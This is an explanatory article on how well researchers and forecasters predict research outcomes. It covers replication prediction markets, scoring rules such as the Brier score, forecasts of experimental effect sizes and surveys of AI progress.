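# How accurately machine learning researchers predict results in their own field

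## Kinds of prediction and how they are scored

Researchers predict results all the time, mostly without writing their predictions down. A psychologist who builds on a colleague's experiment is predicting that the effect is real. A researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, may have ten ideas and enough computing time to test two. Choosing those two implies a prediction that they are the most promising. Researchers spend a good deal of money and effort based on such predictions, but for a long time few people checked how accurate they were.

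Since 2012, economists and psychologists have collected predictions more formally, by asking researchers to forecast a study's outcome before running it. Prediction research in AI developed somewhat separately, through surveys of published researchers, forecasting tournaments and, lately, contests in which people and AI models guess which of two research ideas worked. These involve different kinds of prediction, and someone who is good at one may be very bad at another.

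### Five questions that sound alike

One kind of prediction is whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that it appears again when the study is repeated on new data. For example, a paper might report that a new training method makes models better at arithmetic. A second team then trains new models, writes new problems and checks for the same gain. The forecaster gives a probability that the finding will replicate, and the outcome is either yes or no.

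Scoring a yes-or-no forecast requires a definition of what counts as yes. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled forecasts about 103 findings from four replication projects in psychology, economics and the wider social sciences. Three of the projects counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) The fourth had much larger samples and required a p-value below 0.0001, so a result that passed in one project could fail in another.

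Forecasters can also predict the effect size, which is how large a difference a treatment makes. For two methods of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests that its developers trained it to refuse, the effect size is the gap between their success rates. A gap of 2 points is very different from a gap of 40. People can predict the direction of an effect correctly and still be far off on its size. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, found that in three of the four replication projects they examined, the effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the original studies.

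Forecasters of a new experiment also have less information than forecasters of a replication, who can use the original p-value as a useful clue to whether the finding will replicate. The forecasters in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, which covers a social science programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, had no original p-values and showed little sign of being able to predict the results.

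Another kind of prediction is a choice between two ideas, in which the forecaster names the winner but need not say by how much it wins. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built 1,585 test questions of this kind from conference papers. Each question states a research goal, describes two ideas (two jailbreaking methods, for example) and asks which did better on a set of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to score AI models. The winner is the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks, with at least three benchmarks per question and no ties. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and defines the winner more narrowly, as the idea that scored better on one particular benchmark. An idea that does better on four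 benchmarks out of five is therefore the winner under the first definition, but under the second it wins four comparisons and loses one.

People also forecast the state of the art, the best score any model has reached on a benchmark at a given date. A popular subject is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original maths problems that take specialists hours or days. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back at a personal forecast from August 2025 that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September 2026. The date of a forecast matters a lot. In one survey about scores at the end of 2025, some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model and some after. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath in late 2024 already exceeded the median pre-announcement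 forecast for the end of 2025.

A milestone forecast predicts when a specified event will happen. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, including folding laundry, building a payment website from scratch and solving a Millennium Prize problem. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year if the lab chose to. These forecasts are hard to score because, although a lab's success would show that a task is feasible, nobody can say for certain whether an untried task already is.

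### Scoring a probability

A good probability forecaster needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. The forecaster also needs calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, of the findings a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of holding up, about 70% do. A forecaster can have either ability without the other.

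The Brier score takes account of both. Count an outcome as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between each stated probability *p* and its outcome *o*, square it, and average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25, because every gap is then one half.

In the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled, about 49% of findings replicated, while the average price in the prediction markets was about 0.63. A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so prices work as probabilities. If 49 of 100 findings will replicate, a forecaster who gives every finding the same probability does nothing to distinguish those 49 from the rest, but the choice of probability still affects the score. Saying 49% for every finding gives a Brier score (the mean squared error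 of the forecasts) of 0.49 × 0.51² + 0.51 × 0.49², or about 0.25. Saying 63% gives 0.49 × 0.37² + 0.51 × 0.63², or about 0.27. The difference between the scores is the square of the 14-point gap between 63% and the true rate, so it is purely a penalty for poor calibration.

Two more forecasters can sort the findings by how likely they are to replicate. Both divide them into the same two piles of 50, and 37 findings replicate in the better pile and 12 in the worse. One forecaster gives findings in the better pile a 74% chance of replicating and those in the worse pile 24%, which matches the actual rates exactly. The other gives them 90% and 60%, which is too high.

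| What the forecaster says | Brier score | Mean absolute error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% for everything | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 63% for everything | 0.270 | 0.503 | 0.50 |
| 74% or 24% | 0.187 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 90% or 60% | 0.265 | 0.430 | 0.75 |

The area under the curve measures only discrimination. It is the chance that, given a randomly chosen finding that replicated and another that did not, the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that replicated, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. On the Brier score, the forecaster who says 90% or 60% scores only slightly better than the one who says 63% for every finding. But the first forecaster can tell the findings apart to some degree, and an analyst who learned of the bias could correct the probabilities. No correction could add discrimination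 to a forecast that is the same for every finding.

Mean absolute error is the average gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring. It is easy to interpret, but it can reward exaggeration. Suppose a finding has a 70% chance of replicating. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one who says 100% has an expected error of 0.30. The Brier score, where lower is also better, correctly favors the first forecaster, with expected scores of 0.21 and 0.30. So one method may beat another on absolute error only because its forecasts are more extreme.

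Gordon and colleagues combined the same survey answers into aggregate forecasts in several ways. The mean had an absolute error of 0.422 and the median 0.412. The best survey method, with an error of 0.39, was to round each person's answer to yes or no and take the share of yeses. Rounding pushes the combined forecast towards the extremes, so some of that improvement may be an effect of using absolute error as the measure.

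Combining forecasts generally improves accuracy because errors in different directions cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that all the forecasters share, however many people take part. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, taking the median forecast raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

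Milestone forecasts take more work to combine. Each respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Half of the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, and the other half estimated years for fixed probabilities. The fixed-years version systematically produced later dates, so the final curve combines answers that differ partly because of the question's wording.

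When forecasters predict a number, such as a benchmark score, they usually give a range. If they are well calibrated, their 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. Pawel and Held tested a simple statistical rule which assumed that a replication measures the same underlying effect as the original study. In psychology and the social sciences, its 95% ranges contained only 67–70% of the replication results.

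### Compared with what, and on how many questions?

A score means little without a baseline forecast, a prediction from a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". For a choice between two ideas, the obvious baseline is a coin flip. For replications, it is the overall replication rate. The prediction markets for 18 economics experiments had a Brier score of 0.243, slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. But 11 of the 18 findings replicated, and a forecast of 61% for each would have scored 0.238. Pawel and Held express this comparison as a normalised Brier score, which is the baseline's score minus the forecaster's, divided by the baseline's. Anything above zero beats the baseline, and the economics markets got −0.021. The replication rate is a demanding baseline because nobody knew it in advance.

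Whether forecasters appear accurate can depend on the baseline they are compared with. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists and skilled forecasters scored far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a forecast of "no change" or one that extended the current trend.

The number of questions matters as much. Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, to pick the winner in each of 45 pairs of ideas, with five people judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45, or 48.9%. With 45 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to about 63%, so the researchers may do no better than chance, or they may be able to pick the winner three times in five, which would be useful in a laboratory. Collecting more opinions on each pair would not narrow the interval, because there would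 still be only 45 outcomes. Getting the margin down to 5 points either way would take nearly 400 pairs. The DARPA project had 22 hypotheses, which gives a margin of about 21 points either way for a hit rate near one half.

### Who counts as a machine learning researcher

People often report forecasts about AI as the view of "experts", a word that covers very different groups. The clearest definition is based on publication. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 authors from six of them (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR), and 2,778 replied. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the other rounds, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 1,580 in 2024.

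The response rate was 15%, so the people who answered may have been those most interested in the topic. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the surveyors tried to address this by sending a vague invitation that did not mention risk, offering payment, and comparing respondents with people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84% of it. The latter group tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so their lower participation probably made the forecast dates later. None of this shows that the respondents are good forecasters, and Grace and colleagues call them experts in AI research and "not AI forecasting".

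The 25 researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues were a narrower group. They judged ideas in their own areas, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging, but their publication counts ranged from 2 to 90 papers.

Other panels include a wider range of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, who may not all have trained a model. Todd, a writer on AI, made the FrontierMath forecast as a member of this panel.

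According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament were either specialists in subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions but need not know the subject. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but superforecasters gave the AI progress that actually happened less than half the probability that specialists gave it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends tracking the calibration of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately.

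Open surveys and markets draw people who already care about the subject. Gordon and colleagues recruited traders through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents to one survey as, roughly, junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. In 2023, the published researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047. When progress is fast, forecasters who lean towards fast progress will score well even if they can't tell one benchmark from another. A slow year would raise the superforecasters' scores in the same way.

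## Will a published finding replicate? Prediction markets in psychology and economics

Researchers have been betting on replications since November 2012, when a team of economists and psychologists opened prediction markets on 23 psychology findings that other laboratories were about to retest. Close to 200 published findings now have both a forecast and a result. The forecasters could read the original paper and the replicators' detailed plan before predicting the outcome.

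### How the betting works

Gordon and colleagues describe the procedure, which was much the same in every project. Forecasters filled in a survey, estimating the probability that each finding would replicate. They then received a stake of tokens, which the organisers later converted into money, and spent ten days to two weeks trading contracts. A contract on a finding paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it did not. Someone who thought a finding had a 70% chance of replicating would expect to profit by buying the contract at 0.50 tokens or betting against it at 0.90. Each person's stake was worth $100 in the first project and $50 in the next three.

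With 50 to 100 people trading on dozens of findings, someone who wants to buy will often find nobody who wants to sell. The organisers therefore used an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price at all times and takes the other side of every trade. It sets prices by the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Let *s* be the net number of contracts that the market maker has sold on a finding, counting bets against the finding as negative. Let *b* be the liquidity parameter, a number that the organisers choose in advance. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, give the price formula, here for a contract that pays one token:

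price = e^(s/b) / (1 + e^(s/b))

The price rises a little with every fraction of a contract that someone buys. Adding up all those small payments gives the cost of a whole purchase, which is C(new *s*) − C(old *s*), where

C(s) = b × ln(1 + e^(s/b))

Suppose *b* is 100 and the market has just opened, so *s* is 0 and the price is 0.50. A trader who wants to move the price to 0.70 needs e^(s/100) to equal 0.70/0.30, which means buying 100 × ln(7/3), or about 85 contracts. They cost 100 × ln(10/3) − 100 × ln(2), or about 51 tokens, an average of 0.60 each. The trader collects 85 tokens if the finding replicates, a profit of about 34, and loses the 51 if it does not.

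A trader who believes the probability is 70% has no reason to push the price higher. The expected profit from the 85 contracts is about 8 tokens. Pushing the price to 0.80 would take another 54 contracts at an average of 0.75 each, and the trader thinks each is worth only 0.70, so the expected profit would fall to about 5 tokens. Traders therefore expect to earn the most by leaving the price at their honest estimate. The rule gets its name from the formula for profit, which is 100 × ln(0.70/0.50) if the finding replicates and 100 × ln(0.30/0.50) if it does not. In both cases, the profit is proportional to the change in the logarithm of the probability the trader moved, measured for the outcome that actually occurs.

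In practice, traders run out of tokens long before they have corrected every price they disagree with. A larger *b* makes the price harder for any one person to move, but it also raises the most the organisers can lose on a finding, which is *b* × ln(2), or about 69 tokens in the example. This potential loss is a subsidy that gives informed people a reason to trade.

### Four projects and 103 findings

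Four replication projects had prediction markets. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. The Experimental Economics Replication Project repeated studies from two leading economics journals, and the Social Sciences Replication Project repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. In Many Labs 2, many laboratories repeated the same classic and recent psychology experiments, which gave very large samples.

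Gordon and colleagues counted a market as right if its final price was on the correct side of 0.50, and judged the average survey answer the same way. The last column below shows how often someone would have been right by always guessing the outcome that turned out to be more common.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Markets right | Surveys right | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
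| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social Sciences | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The blog Replication Index argues that only about a quarter of social psychology findings replicate, so anyone who always bets on failure will be right 75% of the time. The table partly supports this kind of objection. In the psychology project, always betting on failure would have beaten the survey, and in economics neither the markets nor the survey did any better than always betting on success. But this strategy requires knowing which outcome is more common in each field. Making the same bet on all 103 findings would have been right only about half the time, while the markets were right on 75 and the surveys on 68.

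Only three of the 31 findings that traders priced below 0.50 replicated, while 25 of the 72 they priced at 0.50 or above failed. A low price therefore reliably predicted failure, but a high price was right only about two times in three. Prices distinguished fairly well between findings that replicated and findings that failed, but they were poorly calibrated, averaging 14 points too high. In the Social Sciences project, Pawel and Held found that a cut-off of about 0.55 separated the successes from the failures perfectly, so the three findings that traders misjudged there must have had prices just above 0.50.

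The averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Subtracting 14 percentage points from every market price would have improved the markets' score to about 0.17. But that correction relies on hindsight, and future traders might be optimistic by a different amount.

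Some of the traders' apparent optimism may be due to replications with samples that were too small. In the psychology and economics projects, the replicators chose samples with about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But published effects tend to be inflated, and if the true effect is half the published size, such a study will detect it only about 37% of the time. Some of the findings that traders wrongly backed may therefore be real. In the Social Sciences project, when a first attempt failed, the replicators collected more data until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. The average price in that project almost matched the replication rate. But small samples can't be the whole explanation, because Many Labs 2 also had large samples and its average price was still 19 points above the replication rate.

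It's not clear that the markets were worth the extra effort. Their seven-finding lead over the surveys could easily be chance (p = 0.29), and the two sets of forecasts were highly correlated (0.85). Traders also had most of their information before trading began, since about 65% of the eventual reduction in error came within an hour of a market's opening.

The more recent *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results. In markets run in 2019 and 2020, people bet on whether students and early-career researchers at the University of Hong Kong would reproduce classic findings about judgement and social behaviour. The markets and the survey were each right on 18 of the 28 findings. Sixteen (57%) replicated, so always betting on success would have been right nearly as often. The average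 price was 0.70, which was again too optimistic. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.08 in the 2019 round, which had only 12 findings, and 0.56 in the 2020 round. The difference may well be noise, and we can't learn much from a single project this small.

### Using a market to choose what to repeat

Repeating a study costs far more than asking people about it, so these forecasts can be used to choose which studies to repeat. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried this on 41 experiments from the journal *PNAS* that had recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team gave each of 162 social scientists 100 tokens worth $50 and told them in advance that it would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with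 the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between.

The random draw gave traders a reason to price the middle studies, because contracts on studies with no chance of being replicated could never pay out. For the same reason, the organisers scaled up payoffs by the inverse of a study's chance of selection. A middle study had a 2 in 17 chance, so its payoffs were multiplied by 8.5.

Ten of the top 12 studies replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%). Both of the randomly chosen studies failed to replicate. The average price for the 26 repeated studies was 58.5%, close to the 54% that replicated. The groups are small, and the 95% intervals run from 52% to 98% for the top group and from 10% to 65% for the bottom. The design also leaves out most of the middle-ranked studies, which are presumably the hardest to forecast. Betting on every study in the top group and against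 every study in the bottom group would have been right 18 times out of 24 (75%). That is about the same as in the earlier markets, even though these studies should have been easier to tell apart.

The bottom group may be more instructive for someone deciding what to trust. Four of the 12 studies that traders thought least likely to replicate did replicate, so a reader who dismissed the whole group based on price would have been wrong about a third of it.

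### SCORE: forecasts for 3,000 papers

The largest test came from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a DARPA-funded programme to find out whether people or software could quickly judge the credibility of social science. Two teams collected human forecasts for about 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets. In repliCATS, people estimated the chance of replication, discussed it in a group and estimated again, and the team then combined their answers mathematically.

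In *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, an appeal for forecasters, the Replication Markets team wrote that earlier markets had been about 75% accurate and that it thought it could beat 80%. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS against 37 replications. Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. The area under the curve, which measures only how well forecasts rank findings that replicated above those that did not, was 0.76 for both. With 37 outcomes, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about 15 points either way, so the result does not show which method is more accurate. It looks much like the pooled result for the earlier markets.

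Those accuracy figures are medians. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and from 59% to 78% for repliCATS. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary from the organisation that coordinated the programme, gives success rates of 76% and 78%, the tops of the two ranges. The repliCATS range is probably so wide because the team computed its group forecasts with 38 different formulas, as described in its dataset paper, *repliCATS-SCORE*. Picking the best of 38 formulas after seeing the outcomes overstates how good the forecasts were, so the medians are fairer.

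SCORE's forecasters predicted the programme's overall replication rate almost exactly. Before they judged any single paper, the organisers asked them what share of the findings would replicate. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average answer from 226 people in August 2019 was 49%. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that replicators then repeated claims from 164 papers, and 49.3% of the papers held up. The forecasters knew the rates from earlier projects, which made the question easier than it sounds. Still, prediction markets tend to overprice individual findings. People seem to know that half of all findings fail, but give a particular paper better odds than that when they read it.

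The forecasters were less accurate about differences between years and disciplines. They expected the replication rate to rise from 43% for papers published in 2009–10 to 55% for those published in 2017–18, but Tyner and colleagues found no significant effect of publication year. The forecasters also expected a rate of 58% in economics and 42% in both psychology and education, but the observed differences between disciplines were small enough to be due to chance.

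### When the experts are too close to the subject

About 80% of respondents to that first SCORE survey worked in academia, mostly at early or middle career stages. They predicted slightly higher replication rates for fields they were interested in than for others (48.7% against 45.6%), a gap that came mainly from economics. Respondents who had taken part in a replication predicted lower overall rates.

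In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers about the first six studies that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance that it would find one as large as the original. Five replications had results by the time of the analysis, and none succeeded by either standard. Forecasting 75% for five findings that all fail gives a Brier score of 0.56, more than twice the 0.25 from forecasting 50% (lower is better). Researchers with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate, but more highly cited researchers were more accurate. This is a starker case of the optimism seen in psychology and economics, though five outcomes are too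 few to say much about cancer researchers in general.

Other evidence also suggests that expertise adds less than one might expect. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* reports that 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 prominent findings would replicate with 59% accuracy, which rose to 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and experienced forecasters who judged 100 claims from early pandemic research.

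### Would the p-value do as well?

Laypeople gain eight points from hearing how strong the evidence is, so experts may also be relying mostly on that information. Gordon and colleagues split their 103 findings at an original p-value of 0.005. About 74% of the findings at or below that line replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. Someone who used only this cut-off to predict which findings would replicate would have been right on 75 of the 103, as many as the markets and seven more than the surveys. The cut-off was not chosen to fit these data, since other researchers had already proposed it as a stricter standard for new discoveries.

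Counting right and wrong calls hides some of what the traders knew, though. With hindsight, the best probabilities to assign under the p-value rule are 74% for one group and 28% for the other, which give a Brier score of about 0.20. The markets scored about 0.19, and would have scored about 0.17 if the traders had not been too optimistic. The traders therefore had some information beyond the p-value category, but not much. Since the p-value takes no work to obtain and a market takes weeks to organise, the objection is strong for anyone who needs only a rough sorting.

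More elaborate statistical models have a mixed record. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a model on data from four replication projects. It predicted 70% of outcomes correctly, and 71% in a preregistered test on studies outside its training data, which is about as good as the markets. Pawel and Held did not train on any replications. Their best model starts from the original effect size, shrinks it towards zero by more when the evidence is weak, and allows the true effect to differ somewhat between the original study and the replication. In economics this model had a slightly better Brier score than the markets (0.227 against 0.243). In the Social Sciences project its score was far worse (0.272 against 0.114), and it could barely tell successes from failures. Those studies came from *Nature* and *Science*, and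 the traders noticed something about them that the model's effect sizes and sample sizes did not capture.

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated systems. According to Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, the systems' scores modestly resembled the human experts' scores but did not separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. A later contest run by the Center for Open Science had better results. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that in the first round the median entry was right 51% of the time and no entry beat a Brier score of 0.25. In the second round the median rose to 63% and nearly every entry beat 0.25. The median area under the curve was 0.66, below the 0.76 that SCORE's human forecasters reached on a different set of claims. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge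 Round 3 Results* reports more uneven results in the third round, with several poor Brier scores.

### What counts as "replicated"

All these accuracy figures depend on how replication is defined. Nearly all the projects counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to the SCORE replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from testing whether the original effect falls inside the range of values that the replication supports. Inflated original effects fail that test even if a smaller effect is real. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data and testing whether the combined result is significant, so the original data count toward their own replication. Other definitions made much less difference in the decision market, where they gave rates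 between 54% and 62%.

The traders knew the definition of replication when they placed their bets, and by that definition they were too optimistic. But the choice of definition affects what their accuracy means. In SCORE, the median correlation between verdicts across pairs of definitions was only 0.51, so a forecaster who looks skilled under one definition could look mediocre under another.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies with SCORE's typical sample sizes and found that no method could reliably determine whether a finding had replicated, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. This limits how accurate any forecaster can appear to be. If a real effect has a 60% chance of reaching significance in a replication, even a forecaster who knows everything about the effect will be wrong 40% of the time.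 When López-Nicolás combined each original study with its replication and corrected for likely bias in the original, the evidence pointed to some effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method. Many of the findings that failed to replicate may therefore be real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported.

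## How large will the effect be? Forecasts of new experiments

Forecasting a replication only requires a yes-or-no answer, but people who want a forecast of a new experiment usually also need to know how large the effect will be. A manager choosing between a cash bonus and a league table, for example, wants to know which will get more work done and whether the difference is big enough to be worth the money.

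*Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), by the economists DellaVigna and Pope, is the most detailed test of whether researchers can answer such questions. They paid 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Everyone earned $1 and read the same instructions apart from one paragraph, which came in 18 versions. Some versions offered a bonus for every 100 points. Others offered a donation to the Red Cross, promised to tell workers how they ranked, or just asked them to try as hard as they could. About 550 people saw each version, so the average scores are fairly precise, with standard errors of 23 to 32 points.

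### Forecasting 15 treatments from three results

Before looking at the full results, DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists to forecast them, and 208 completed every forecast. The forecasters saw the average scores for three treatments: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. For each of the other 15 treatments, they used a slider to predict the average score, from 1,000 to 2,500 points. They could also try the task themselves.

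To encourage careful forecasts, DellaVigna and Pope promised five randomly chosen respondents $1,000 each, minus the person's mean squared error divided by 200. A chosen respondent whose forecasts were all off by 100 points would have a mean squared error of 10,000 and receive $950. Because the penalty is based on squared error, forecasters do best by entering the average score they expect.

The main measure of accuracy was the mean absolute error, which for individual academics averaged 169 points across the 15 treatments. The average of all 208 forecasts had an error of 93 points, about 5% of a typical score, and it beat 96% of the academics. Its correlation with the actual scores was 0.77. On any one treatment, 37% of the academics typically did better than the average forecast, but they were different people each time. Averaging just a few forecasts gives much of the benefit. The average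 of five academics' forecasts had an error of 114 points, and the average of 20 had an error of 99.

The typical academic did much worse than a simple baseline. The three scores that everyone saw average 1,908, and entering that number for all 15 treatments would have given an error of 129 points. The average of the academics' forecasts was more accurate than this baseline, which also could not have shown which treatment worked best. The academics had trouble even with the easiest question, which was about a treatment that paid 4 cents per 100 points. The screen showed the results for a lower and a higher rate, and the midpoint of those results is 2,102. The workers scored 2,132, and the academics missed by 88 points on average.

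Other experts might well have made two of the average forecast's mistakes. One treatment paid only 1 cent per 1,000 points. On average, the academics expected this to raise scores by 136 points compared with no bonus, but it raised them by 362. For every 100 points, two other treatments offered lotteries worth the same amount on average, either a 1% chance of $1 or a 50% chance of 2 cents. Behavioural economists have long argued that people give small probabilities too much weight, and the academics expected the 1% lottery to do slightly better. But workers scored 1,896 with the 1% lottery and 1,977 with the 50% one.

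The average forecast also understated differences between treatments. When one treatment beat another by 100 points, the average forecasts for the two tended to differ by only about 53 points.

### Ranking treatments and judging their size

DellaVigna and Pope gave the same survey to students and to Mechanical Turk workers who had not taken part in the experiment. They also compared everyone's ranking of the 15 treatments with the true ranking by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one.

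| Forecasters | Number | Error of one person (points) | Error of the group's average forecast (points) | Rank correlation, one person | Rank correlation, group's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 208 | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students in economics | 147 | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
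| Mechanical Turk workers | 762 | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The academics were much better than the Mechanical Turk workers at predicting how many points people would score, but no better at ranking the treatments. The workers' average forecast gave the most accurate ranking. The gap between 0.83 and 0.95 may not mean much, though, because there were only 15 treatments and some were nearly tied. For example, people scored 1,907 when 1 cent went to the Red Cross and 1,918 when 10 cents did.

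The workers' errors came mostly from a shared bias. A quarter of them forecast an overall average at least 200 points too low, perhaps because the sliders started towards the left of the scale. Errors like this don't change the order of the treatments, so a manager who only wants to find the best incentive could ask a few hundred people online. Someone who needs to know whether the extra work will cover the cost of the bonus would do better to ask academics, or to correct the online forecasts using a known result.

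### Dozens of treatments at once

A megastudy tests many treatments on the same population at once, using the same measure of success. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tried 54 four-week digital programmes to get members of an American fitness chain to exercise more. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* reports that some programmes raised gym visits by 9–27%, but only 8% of the programmes changed behaviour measurably after the four weeks. The most successful programme gave small rewards for returning to the gym after a missed workout, according to a later paper, *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. Milkman and colleagues also asked outside judges to forecast the results, but the judges could not tell which programmes would work best.

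This result is worse than the typing study's, but the forecasting problem was also harder. The typing treatments ranged from no pay to 80 cents for reaching a target, and the scores differed by up to 600 points, about 20 times the standard error. The gym programmes all offered fairly light encouragement. With about 61,000 members spread over more than 50 programmes, chance will have changed the order of programmes with similar effects, so even a forecaster who knew the true effects would not have matched the measured ranking.

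### Trends in society

Social scientists have not done well at forecasting social trends. A trend reflects the combined effect of everything that happens, whereas an experiment changes one thing and holds most others constant. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments on 12 measures of American life, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of past data and forecast each of the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, many of them new, received six more months of data and forecast the last six of those 12 months.

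The measures use different scales, so the organisers divided each team's error by the normal amount of movement in the data:

scaled error = average gap between forecast and outcome / average month-to-month change in the past data

Suppose life satisfaction usually moves by 0.1 from one month to the next. A team that misses by 0.3 on average has a scaled error of 3.

The organisers compared the teams with three simple statistical rules: the historical average, a straight trend line, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen in the past. As a group, the scientists were significantly more accurate than all three rules on one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and five in the second. Beating all three is a demanding standard, because nobody knows in advance which rule will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three rules on three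 measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. For political polarisation in the second tournament, the trend line's error was about half the scientists'.

Overall, the scientists were about as accurate as a sample of 802 members of the public, mostly without specialist knowledge, who saw the same data. The scientists were significantly better on four measures: life satisfaction, polarisation, and two measures of bias about gender and careers.

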